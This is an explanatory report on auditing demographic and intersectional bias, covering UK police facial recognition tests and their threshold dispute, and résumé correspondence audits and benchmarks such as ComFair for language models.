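The software comes from the company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested it for the Home Office, which published the results as *Facial Recognition Technologies* in December 2025. The test used photographs of 401 people, mostly actors and extras, with some teenage police cadets. London's Metropolitan Police had collected several pictures of each person in 2022, including selfies and phone snapshots. The laboratory searched for these faces among about 180,000 real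 custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 from each combination of two genders and three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and white).

It ran 3,513 "mated" searches, where the database held another photograph of the person and the software should have found it. It also ran 3,914 "non-mated" searches, where the database held no photograph of the person, so any match was wrong. The *false positive identification rate* is the share of non-mated searches that return a match above the threshold.

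The threshold is the similarity score that a photograph must reach before the software returns it. Without one, the software always returns the closest faces it can find. It then put the right person first in all but three of the mated searches, but every non-mated search brought up somebody who was not the person in the picture. A higher threshold removes wrong matches at the cost of some right ones:

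| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

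The size of the bias depends on both the threshold and the measure. At a threshold of 0.80, Black women's false positive rate is almost 100 times white women's, and newspapers reported that ratio. But white women's rate of 0.1% has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, so the true ratio could be very different. At 0.70, the ratio is only about 5, but the gap between the two rates is 57 percentage points, up from 10 at 0.80.

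### Black women's false positives

These are the results at a threshold of 0.80, with the number of people in each group:

| Group | People | False positive rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 203 | 3.8% | 0.9 |
| Men | 198 | 1.5% | 0.5 |
| Asian | 98 | 4.0% | 1.1 |
| Black | 111 | 5.5% | 1.5 |
| White | 168 | 0.04% | 0.04 |
| Asian women | 53 | 3.0% | 0.9 |
| Asian men | 45 | 5.3% | 2.2 |
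| Black women | 60 | 9.9% | 2.6 |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% | 0.3 |
| White women | 82 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| White men | 86 | 0.0% | 0.0 |

Women's rate is 2.3 points higher than men's overall. Within each ethnic group, however, the difference between women and men is:

- Black: 9.9 − 0.4 = 9.5 points higher for women
- Asian: 3.0 − 5.3 = 2.3 points lower for women (not statistically significant)
- White: 0.1 − 0.0 = 0.1 points higher for women (not statistically significant)

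If gender had the same effect in every ethnic group, these three differences would be about equal. Adding the separate effects of being Black and being a woman to the rate for white men gives a predicted rate of 0.5% for Black women. The actual rate is 9.4 points higher, and this gap is the interaction.

An auditor who looked at one attribute at a time would correctly report that the software makes more false matches for women than for men, and more for Black people than for white people. But the 5.5% rate for Black people averages a high rate for Black women and a much lower rate for Black men, which is close to white men's. The gender gap also comes entirely from Black women, because without them women's rate would be about 1.2%, slightly lower than men's.

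Sixty Black women is a small sample, and the roughly ten searches for each woman are not independent, because a woman who resembles someone in the database may produce a false match repeatedly. If the searches were independent, the standard error for Black women would be about 1.2 points instead of 2.6. Even with the larger standard error, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between Black women and Black men runs from about 4 to 15 points.

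The National Physical Laboratory reported 17 significance tests on these two error types without correcting for their number. With a Bonferroni correction, the gap between Black women and Black men would still be significant, but the gap between all women and all men (p = 0.025) would not. Unusually, dividing the data more finely makes a finding more certain here, because averaging Black women with everyone else hides most of the effect.

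The false positive rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those aged 42 and over (0.1%). Young Black women may therefore fare worse than Black women as a whole, but the laboratory published no rates for age, ethnicity and gender combined. Dividing the sample by all three, with four age bands, would have left an average of about 16 people in each subgroup.

### Black men and missed matches

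At a threshold of 0.90, the software returned no false positives, but it missed some people in mated searches, where the person searched for is in the database. It found the right person in 83.0% of these searches for Black men, compared with 90.1% for Black women, 90.5% for white men, 92.1% for white women, 96.9% for Asian women and 99.0% for Asian men. The difference between Black men and Black women was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051), so the order of those two groups is uncertain. The rate for Black people overall was significantly lower than the rate for white people.

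An auditor therefore can't say which subgroup the software serves worst without specifying which error matters. A missed match may benefit a suspect, but police also use these searches to identify missing or dead people, and in those cases a missed match could leave a family without news.

### Who a false match affects

In a non-mated search, the police database has no photograph of the person being searched for. A false match therefore identifies someone else in the database, usually of the same ethnicity and gender. The 9.9% rate comes from searches for Black women's faces, but the people at risk of becoming suspects are mostly other Black women who have been in custody at some time. Some of these women should no longer be in the database. Police inspectors found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective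 Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of reporting by the *Guardian*.

How many Black women this affects also depends on whose pictures the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory calculated who would be the top match in non-mated searches at a threshold of 0.70, first with equal numbers of pictures from each group and then with pictures in proportion to national arrest figures:

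| Group | Share of arrests | Share of false top matches, equal searches | Share of false top matches, searches in proportion to arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1% | 37% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| Asian women | 1% | 20% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| White women | 13% | 8% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 4% | 29% |

The laboratory concluded that the choice of people to search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. The table supports this, as Black women's share of the false matches falls from 37% to 9% with no change to the software. But the algorithm still matters a great deal, since Black women make up 1% of arrests and 9% of the false matches. Arrests are also not a neutral baseline, because they partly reflect whom the police decide to stop and arrest.

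Raising the threshold reduces false matches for everyone, but it helps some groups more than others. In 1,000 non-mated searches that follow the arrest figures, software with no threshold would wrongly rank a white man first about 470 times and a Black woman about 40 times. At a threshold of 0.70, false matches would fall by about 92% for white men, to about 38, and by about 70% for Black women, to about 12.

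### The dispute over the threshold

The police learned of the bias more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs received the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

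The council and the Home Office would not tell the reporters which threshold the police now use. But the Home Office has written that at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 or below. If the Home Office took its figure from the same test, the police were using a setting at which at least a tenth of searches for Black women who are not in the database return a false match. The Home Office described this as bias "in a limited set of circumstances".

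Nobody has published how many of the lost leads were correct. On the laboratory's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. If police pictures were as clear, most of the lost leads would have been false. But a blurred picture gets a low score even when compared with a photograph of the right person, so a high threshold may discard many correct matches on police pictures. The police could find out by following up a sample of the discarded matches.

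DESIblitz quoted the police lead for the database as saying that the council had gone back to the old threshold to protect the public and that existing safeguards would deal with the bias. The main safeguard is that a trained operator and then an investigator look at each possible match. The laboratory did not test how well they do this, and the task is hard because the software has already picked the most similar faces out of millions. According to Bot Mutiny, inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead, not evidence. That makes it harder to rely on human checks to correct a known bias.

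Ministers heard about the bias in October 2024, according to a written answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of it more than a year later. Its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

### The replacement algorithm

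The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports much better results for it. Idemia's software scores matches on a different scale. On the same photographs, every correct match scored at least 3981 and every wrong one at most 3051. With any threshold between those scores, the software made no mistakes, so error rates did not differ between groups.

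The laboratory also tried thresholds outside that range to see where bias might appear. At a low threshold that gave a 5% false positive rate overall, Black women had the highest rate (9.1%), compared with 3.6% for Black men, 3.2% for white women and 3.8% for white men. The differences among the six subgroups were not significant (p = 0.068). At a very high threshold, the software found the right person in 90.2% of searches for Black women and 95.3% for Black men, a difference that was just significant (p = 0.04). Black women had the worst figures for both kinds of error, whereas Cognitec's software had missed Black men most often.

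A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". That is true only within a range of thresholds, so the police will have to choose the threshold carefully and keep to it even when they want more leads. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that differences between demographic groups also persist in US government tests of software that compares two photographs.

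### Live cameras

Live face recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. A false alert may lead an officer to stop the wrong person. As of March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used it, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested another company's software on videos in which the same 401 people walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about 4,000 times. The watchlist held 180,000 photographs, far more than any the police had used. At a threshold of 55, which some forces have used, the software produced seven false alerts, involving one Black woman, one Black man and one Asian man. The laboratory found no significant differences between groups and judged the software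 equitable at that setting, but seven alerts are too few to reveal any but a very large difference.

At lower thresholds, Black women had an unusually high false positive rate. At a threshold of 40, it was 10.2%, compared with 3.1% for Black men and 0.2% for white women. This resembles the Cognitec result but doesn't independently confirm it, because both tests involved the same 60 Black women and the same custody photographs. If a few of the women happen to look like someone in those photographs, they could raise the rate for every algorithm.

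The number of false alerts is roughly proportional to the length of the watchlist. Police guidance suggests keeping the false alert rate below 1 in 1,000. At a threshold of 50, the laboratory estimated the rate for Black women at about 1 in 375 with a watchlist of 18,000 and 1 in 3,750 with a watchlist of 1,800. It judged the first rate unfair and the second fair, although Black women would be just as overrepresented among the false alerts in both cases. Like Himmelreich and colleagues, the laboratory applied a minimum standard to the worst-served group instead of requiring equal rates.

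With a threshold of 55 and a watchlist of 18,000, the estimated rate for Black women is about 1 in 1,200, which barely meets the standard. The standard error is as large as the estimate, so the true rate could easily be too high to meet the standard.

*Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, by Wilding and Booth, reports on a street test of the same technology that University of Cambridge researchers ran for Essex Police. The researchers had 188 actors walk past working police cameras in Chelmsford. The system recognized only about half of those on the watchlist, compared with 89% in the laboratory's test. It was significantly more likely to recognize Black participants than others, so a wanted person who is Black runs a greater risk of arrest than one who is white. It misidentified only six people, but four of them were Black, in a sample that was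 one-quarter Black. Chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided about 4% of the time.

The ICO's *why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirmed that Essex Police had paused its face recognition cameras over the risk of bias. The force later said it had revised its procedures and was ready to start using them again.

### From test photographs to police work

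The drop from 89% to about half suggests that laboratory results may not predict how well the software works in practice. In the tests of Cognitec's and Idemia's software, the faces were large, in focus and mostly unobstructed, and the photographers retook many of the poor shots. Police often have much worse pictures. The inspectors found that some users had searched with blurred images or images containing several faces, as Bot Mutiny reported. A threshold that perfectly separates right from wrong matches in the laboratory may not do so on a frame from a shop's security camera.

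The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test database and has a different makeup. If it follows the arrest figures, it holds about six times as many photographs of Black women as the test database did, but more than 400 times as many of white men. More photographs mean more potential lookalikes, so at the same threshold every group's false positive rate would probably rise, and white men's might rise the most. The gap between Black women and white men could be quite different in use, and Idemia's range of error-free thresholds could shrink or disappear.

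Researchers also cannot test groups that their labels omit. The laboratory recruited 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity but gave no separate rates for them. Like Buolamwini and Gebru, it sorted everyone into two genders. The photographs have no label for class, though class may affect who ends up in a custody database and who can afford a lawyer after a false match.

A set of photographs also can't show whom the police choose to scan, or how often a false match leads to a wrongful arrest. In 2025, ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people South Wales officers scanned with their phones, but only about 7% of the local population and 11% of those arrested, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). Even an algorithm with identical error rates for everyone would produce more false matches per resident in groups the police scan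 more often. The 24% covers men and women of all ethnic minorities together, so we can't use it to work out how often officers scanned Black women.

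## Language models tested with paired résumés and edited prompts

The police face tests relied on photographs of 60 Black women. Researchers testing a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can create as many fictional Black women as job applicants as they need. They write a résumé, copy it, change the name at the top and ask the model about each copy. The results conflict on basic points, such as whether the models favor men or women.

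### How a correspondence audit works

A *correspondence audit* submits applications that are identical except for a cue to identity, such as a name, and compares the responses. Economists used these audits on employers first. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job ads in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with distinctively white names, such as Emily and Greg, got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha and Jamal, an impact ratio of about 0.67. In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters reported a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points from about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies.

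Because the paired applicants have the same qualifications, the auditor doesn't need to know who would have done the job well.

But readers can infer more than race and gender from a name. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) cites research by the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis showing that people see names often given by highly educated mothers of a racial group as less typical of that group than names often given by less educated mothers. Names can also suggest a region or a period of immigration. If a model gives Lakisha a lower score than Emily, it may be responding to race, to class or to both together. An auditor could separate these effects by choosing names from several levels of mothers' education within each race. Otherwise, an experiment on race and gender also varies class without measuring it.

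Researchers can avoid this by writing "Black woman" in the profile. But few real applicants do that, and a model may respond differently to an explicit label.

The number of names matters too. *Fragile preferences*, a study of how the order of options affects models' choices, found that models favor particular names regardless of the race they suggest. If an auditor represents Black women with three names and the model happens to score one of them low, Black women as a group will seem to be at a disadvantage. Running another 10,000 résumés with the same three names won't correct the mistake.

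### Do models favor white men?

The best-known early evidence that language models show intersectional bias comes from Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). It tested embedding models, which turn each document into a point in space. Software can use these points to rank résumés by how close they are to a job description, without a chatbot giving a verdict. According to the University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024), the study used more than 550 résumés and three models. White names came out ahead in 85% of tests and women's names in 11%. Black men's names never came out ahead of white men's. These figures measure how consistently the models ranked one group above another, but not how large the differences were.

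Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, got a very different result when they tested 14 chat models. They took 6,007 entry-level US job postings and created four pairs of candidates for nearly all of them, 24,024 pairs in total. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to call the candidate. They then compared men with women in the same way, using 48,048 pairs and 13 of the models.

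These are some of the results, in percentage points, with the callback rate from the race test:

| Model | Released | Callback rate | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
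| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Only pairs where the candidates get different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo called back only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.12% of the 24,024 pairs. In the other 94%, both candidates got the same answer.

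GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favored white names or men's names. The other 13 models in the race test either favored Black names or had no significant gap, and the other 12 in the gender test either favored women or had no significant gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training, meant to make models behave acceptably, first reversed the bias and then reduced it. That is plausible, but they had only one model from 2023 and didn't test the explanation.

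They also note that GPT-3.5-turbo's race gap is larger than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found among employers. Comparing the gaps in points is misleading because GPT-3.5-turbo called back 91% of candidates, so its impact ratio for Black names is about 0.98. Claude 3 Haiku had the worst of these results by the four-fifths rule, calling back roughly 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 0.79 for men.

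Another reason for doubt is that GPT-oss-120b, a model not in the table, had a callback rate of 13% in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the prompt was the same. Names are unlikely to account for such a large difference, and the paper doesn't explain it.

### The same model, opposite answers

The finding that GPT-3.5-turbo favored men conflicts with *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024), in which GPT-3.5 scored women's résumés higher than men's. The model scored about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs on a scale of 0 to 100.

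*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier résumé tests of the same version of ChatGPT 3.5 that also disagree. One found extensive gender and racial bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation.

The question the model is asked may explain some of this. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked seven older models three questions about the same 120 résumés: how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and what to pay them. Across all the models, women were about 14% more likely than men to be hired. Most of the models also offered women less money, but the average difference was under three cents on the dollar. An auditor would therefore report a bias in favor of women after asking only about hiring, but a bias against them after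 asking only about pay.

Each of these audits measured how one version of a model answered one question about one set of résumés, so none of them measured a fixed attitude toward women. The more recent evidence leans toward higher ratings for women and minorities. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models* describes an audit by Prasanna Tambe and others with the same result. But these results are averages, and they may not hold for Black men.

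### How an average can hide a penalty on Black men

An and colleagues published scores for all four subgroups. These are GPT-3.5's average scores relative to white men's, after adjusting for qualifications. The last column shows the change in the chance of being hired if an employer hired everyone who scored 80 or more, which was about 35% of candidates:

| Group | Score | Chance of being hired |
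|---|---|---|
| White men | 0 | 0 |
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 points |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 points |
| Black women | +0.379 | +1.7 points |

Black men scored 0.303 points lower than white men, while Black women scored 0.156 points higher than white women. Averaging these opposite effects leaves Black candidates 0.074 points below white candidates, a difference that was not significant at the 5% level despite the very large sample. An auditor who tested race alone might reasonably have reported no clear bias.

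If the separate effects of being Black and being a woman added up, Black women would have scored 0.080 points below white men. They scored 0.379 points above, so the interaction is 0.459 points in their favor, which is larger than any subgroup difference in the table.

The effects are small but fairly well established. If the four groups are the same size, the hiring rates in the table give an impact ratio of about 0.91 for Black men compared with Black women, which passes the four-fifths rule. The penalty on Black men appeared consistently across 500 random subsamples, each a fifth of the data. It also appeared both in jobs with many Black workers and in jobs with few.

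In the 2025 version in the journal *PNAS Nexus*, An and colleagues added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. All five models favored women, and the researchers write in the abstract that "many" of them were biased against Black men. In their own summary for VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), they write "most" in one place and describe the pattern as consistent across all five in another, so "most" is the safer reading.

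Both this study and Wilson and Caliskan's found that Black men had the worst outcomes, though their results for women differ. The VoxDev article suggests that the models have picked up stereotypes specific to Black men, and that developers' attempts to remove bias may have overcorrected in favor of women. Scores alone can't confirm either explanation, but they show that the subgroup with the worst outcome need not be the one that seems to have the most disadvantages. An auditor who adds only Black women to a single-attribute audit could therefore still miss the bias against Black men.

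The results Gao and colleagues published don't rule out that the newer models they tested also penalize Black men. DeepSeek-V3.1's callback rate was 1.04 percentage points higher for Black names than for white names. If men and women made up equal shares of the pairs, this gap could reflect an advantage of about 1 point for both Black men and Black women, or a 3-point advantage for Black women and a 1-point penalty for Black men. For the gender test, the researchers created a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman for each set of qualifications, but they reported only the overall gaps by race and by gender. Publishing each model's callback rates for the four groups would show whether it penalized Black men, without another experiment.

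### Effects in no single direction

Webster tested eight chatbots through their free public versions, as a hurried manager might use them. Five came in both a fast and a slower "thinking" version, making 13 variants. The audit used three résumés: a strong one for a finance job, a reasonable one for a human resources (HR) job and a weak one for a fraud prevention job. Each appeared with Black, Hispanic and white names for men and women, and once with the name removed. Each chatbot rated the résumés from 1 to 100.

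There was no common ranking of the six groups. The clearest illustration is the HR résumé, as rated by two models from Google. The figures are differences from the score for the same résumé without a name:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| White men | −14.9 | −1.6 |
| White women | −5.4 | +1.8 |
| Black men | −5.3 | −6.4 |
| Black women | −6.0 | +2.0 |
| Hispanic men | −3.3 | +0.8 |
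| Hispanic women | −4.8 | +0.7 |

The faster model scored white men lower than the other three groups, and the slower one scored Black men lower. In the faster model, Black men and white women each scored almost 10 points above white men. Adding these two differences predicts that Black women would score 19.1 points above white men, but they scored only 8.9 above. The interaction is therefore about −10 points, though it reflects a penalty on white men rather than on Black women. In the slower model, the interaction is about +5 points. An audit that reports only the size of an interaction doesn't show which group was penalized.

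Both of these interactions were significant at the 5% level (p = 0.023 and 0.029). But with 13 model variants and three résumés, there were 39 tests, and about two would be significant by chance. Webster rightly calls the interactions exploratory. Some comparisons with the nameless résumé remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, including one in which LeChat, the French company Mistral's chatbot, penalized white men for the HR job.

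Gemini 2.5 Flash also scored the weak résumé 8 to 24 points lower with a name from any of the six groups than with no name. Adding any name seems to have lowered the score. Comparing only named candidates would not have shown this.

Some chatbots appeared fair because they were poor at telling candidates apart. A program that gives nearly everyone the same high score will pass almost any bias test, but an employer can't use it to choose anyone. Grok 3 showed no difference between groups on the finance and HR résumés. Webster then asked the chatbots to rate each résumé for jobs it didn't match. For the HR position, Grok gave the HR résumé 92, the fraud résumé 92 and the finance résumé 89, while ChatGPT's fast version gave them 83, 61 and 24.

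### When the job ad changes the result

In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), of the Japanese company Recruit, kept the candidates the same and changed the job ads. They tested six small models that anyone can download, and used explicit labels such as "Black or African American" instead of names.

In one experiment, the models acted as recruiters and rated how well a job suited a candidate on a scale from 1 to 10. Some ads promised equal opportunity and welcomed underrepresented groups. Others offered the same jobs but asked for "seamless cultural fit" or a polished style. With the welcoming ads, Black candidates averaged 8.45 and white candidates 7.16. With the "cultural fit" ads, the averages were 6.25 and 6.16, respectively.

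The researchers describe the second kind of ad as penalizing non-white candidates, since their scores fell further. But Black candidates still scored about the same as white ones, so they had lost an advantage. An auditor who used only the first kind of ad would report a strong bias in favor of Black candidates, while one who used only the second would report almost none. An and colleagues, however, got much the same results from GPT-3.5 whether or not the ad included an equal opportunity statement. The newer study used ads that differed more from each other, and it tested different models.

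Women's average score fell from 7.53 for ads that used words such as "collaborative" to 6.72 for ads that used words such as "competitive". Men's scores fell much less, from 7.11 to 6.85.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi also looked for an interaction between race and gender and found none, but only in a different task, in which the models played job seekers and rated their own interest in the ads. This finding therefore doesn't contradict the results for Black men. With the "cultural fit" ads, average interest on the 10-point scale was 6.80 when a model played a Black woman and 6.78 when it played a Black man. Within each race, the gap between men and women was at most 0.16 points.

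That is decent evidence against a large interaction in this task, but we can infer little from it about how the models score candidates. The recruiter experiments never combined race with gender. The researchers also averaged results across six models, which can hide interactions that differ between models. Averaging Webster's two Gemini models, for example, would have partly canceled their opposite interactions.

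### Editing test questions: ComFair

Besides résumés, researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, to test language models for stereotypes. Most of the questions concern one attribute at a time. An early study, *Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models* (2021), examined text that models wrote about people described by gender, religion and disability. It found that bias toward a combination was hard to estimate from bias toward each attribute. The text varied in subject as well as in how positive it was, which modestly supports the claim that combined harms can differ in kind from harms tied to a single attribute.

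Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, built a benchmark called ComFair by adding attributes to existing questions. It works like this:

1. They start with a question about one attribute. In one example, a college counselor advises a man and a woman. The woman is good at science and wants to major in math, while the man wants to switch to film. The model has to say who wants to major in a technical subject.
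2. Another model, GPT-5.2, inserts a second attribute. The man and woman become "an Asian man and an Asian woman". Both get the same label, so it doesn't give away the answer.
3. GPT-5.2 checks that nothing else has changed and that the result makes sense. It would reject "child female employee", for example.
4. The researchers put both versions to the model they are testing. The right answer is still the woman, but in this example the model switched to the Asian man.

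The result is 479,066 edited items. Two experts checked a tenth of them and approved 93.5%. If that sample is typical, about 31,000 items break the researchers' own rules, so small reported changes may be less reliable.

ComFair's *aggravation rate* is the share of right answers that become wrong after the edit. Its *masking rate* is the share of wrong answers that become right, so called because an auditor who sees only the edited question would miss the original mistake.

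Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. After the edit, 45 of those answers become wrong and 45 of the other 100 become right. The model's accuracy is still 90%, even though 90 answers have changed. The aggravation rate is 5% (45 of 900), and the masking rate is 45% (45 of 100).

### What happened to ten models

In one of ComFair's four tasks, models decide whether a statement is biased. The score, F1, combines how many of the biased statements a model catches with how often it is right when it calls a statement biased, and a perfect score is 1. These are results for six of the ten models on items about gender, before and after adding a race:

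| Model | Original | "White" added | "Black" added | Aggravation, "Black" | Masking, "Black" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.471 | 0.353 | 0.641 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.576 | 0.507 | 0.649 | 36% | 44% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.653 | 0.700 | 0.801 | 17% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.560 | 0.562 | 0.626 | 28% | 33% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.851 | 0.849 | 0.861 | 5% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0% | 0% |

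Adding "Black" raised the scores of nine of the ten models and left the tenth unchanged, while adding "White" raised five and lowered four. These models seem to detect sexism more often when the people are Black, perhaps because their training included many warnings about racism. A developer could get a better result on gender bias just by choosing a test with Black characters.

Qwen3-8B's score of 0.891, the best in the table, is less impressive than it looks. A model that called every statement biased would get the same score if about 80% of the statements were biased. Qwen3-8B may have done this, since none of its answers changed between right and wrong. As with Grok and the résumés, consistent answers don't necessarily mean that the model assessed the content.

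Small changes in the published F1 scores could reflect the choice of items. On items about race, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.863 to 0.886 when the researchers added "female", although again no answer changed between right and wrong. The two sets of items must therefore have differed in some other way. The choice of items can't explain large differences such as Claude's, where many answers did change.

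To check whether any extra word would affect a model's answers, Zhang and colleagues inserted "standing" instead of a race into questions from a different task, in which models choose between answers. Across five models, "standing" lowered the average score by 0.008, while "White" raised it by 0.025 and "Black" by 0.102, so the effect wasn't just due to an extra word. But the two Qwen models barely changed, and almost all of the increase came from the other three.

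In the other tasks, models write text, and GPT-5.2 rates it for bias from 0 to 100. When models continued a prompt containing a gender stereotype, adding "White" raised the bias score for all ten. Results for "Black" depended on the judge. A second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rated the same text, and the researchers reported its scores for six of the ten models. For four of those six, adding "Black" raised GPT-5.2's bias scores but lowered DeepSeek's. People who rated some of the text usually agreed with GPT-5.2 on the direction of the changes. An independent judge was a sensible precaution because GPT-5.2 also wrote and checked the edits, and the disagreement leaves the effect of "Black" on written text unsettled.

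The researchers report that the ranking of models often changed after they added attributes, which matters to a company that chooses a model by its fairness score. In the published race and gender results, however, some of these changes are trivial. On the multiple-choice task, adding "Black" to gender items moved the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 from fourth place to eighth, but its score fell only from 0.968 to 0.956. On the task in the table, no model moved more than two places. A buyer should worry more about a model whose score shifts by 0.17 when one word changes than about the order of nearly tied models.

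ComFair tests whether a benchmark's result changes when an attribute is added. Both people in a question get the same new attribute, so the test doesn't measure whether a model treats Black women worse than white men. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against reading the results as estimates of real-world harm.

*WinoIdentity*, a 2025 benchmark by Khan and colleagues, has 245,700 items, all of one type and with one or two attributes each, according to Zhang and colleagues. A model has to work out whom a word such as "she" refers to, and Khan's team compares how confident it is for different identities. Confidence can differ even when accuracy doesn't. If a model is 95% sure of a correct answer about a white man and 55% sure of one about a Black woman, both answers count as correct, but the second could easily change. ComFair covers more kinds of task and more attributes at once, but it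 records only whether the answer changed and how biased the text was.

### Testing class directly

Résumé audits usually bring in class only by accident, through names. With a medical vignette, a short invented case, an auditor can specify class directly. The auditor might write 16 versions of a case about a patient with chest pain, varying whether the patient lives in a shelter or owns a house, has a high or low income, is Black or white, and is gay or straight. The auditor can then compare the tests and treatments a model recommends to see whether, for instance, homeless Black patients get fewer scans than the separate effects of homelessness and race would predict.

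The results are harder to interpret than those for names, because a patient's name should not affect their treatment but their housing sometimes should. A patient with no refrigerator may need a different drug, and one with nowhere to recover may need a longer hospital stay. An auditor therefore can't assume that every difference is unfair, and needs doctors to judge what each patient requires. Still, race or sexuality would rarely justify treating chest pain differently, and a patient's income is a poor reason to withhold a scan they need.

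Tests of language models in medicine have also produced conflicting results. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reviews 24 studies published from 2021 to 2024. One found no discernible gender bias when GPT-4 and Google's Bard identified emotions, while another found significant gender bias in recommendation letters written by GPT-3.5.

Of ComFair's 11,745 original items for recognizing bias, 2,694 concern socioeconomic status, and the researchers expanded these into more than 83,000 versions by adding age, gender and race. But their published results for each model cover only race and gender. Separate results for poor Black women and poor white men would be useful.

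### Realism and control

An experimenter who changes only a name can be confident that the name caused any difference, but few applicants will ever face the situation being tested. Gao and colleagues used real job postings but showed the models only the company, job title, place and date. They left out the text of the ad, although ad text made a large difference to the models that Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested. They also turned off step-by-step reasoning in some models and allowed only a one-word answer, while an employer might allow both reasoning and longer answers.

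Recruiters also compare candidates with one another, and when a language model does this, the order of the candidates can affect its choice. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini chose between a man and a woman and picked the woman 54.8% of the time, but it picked the candidate in its preferred position 92.8% of the time. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* varies the order so that position doesn't distort the results. It also replaces the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" to test how models choose without any sign of gender.

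Correspondence audits that shuffle the candidates may remove a cause of real disparities. If an employer's software lists applicants alphabetically, a preference for the first candidate would favor ethnic groups whose surnames tend to come early in the alphabet. If it lists them by application date, the same preference would favor people who heard about the job first, perhaps from friends at the company. Like General Motors' seniority rule, neither system mentions race or sex, and these audits will not detect a problem with either.

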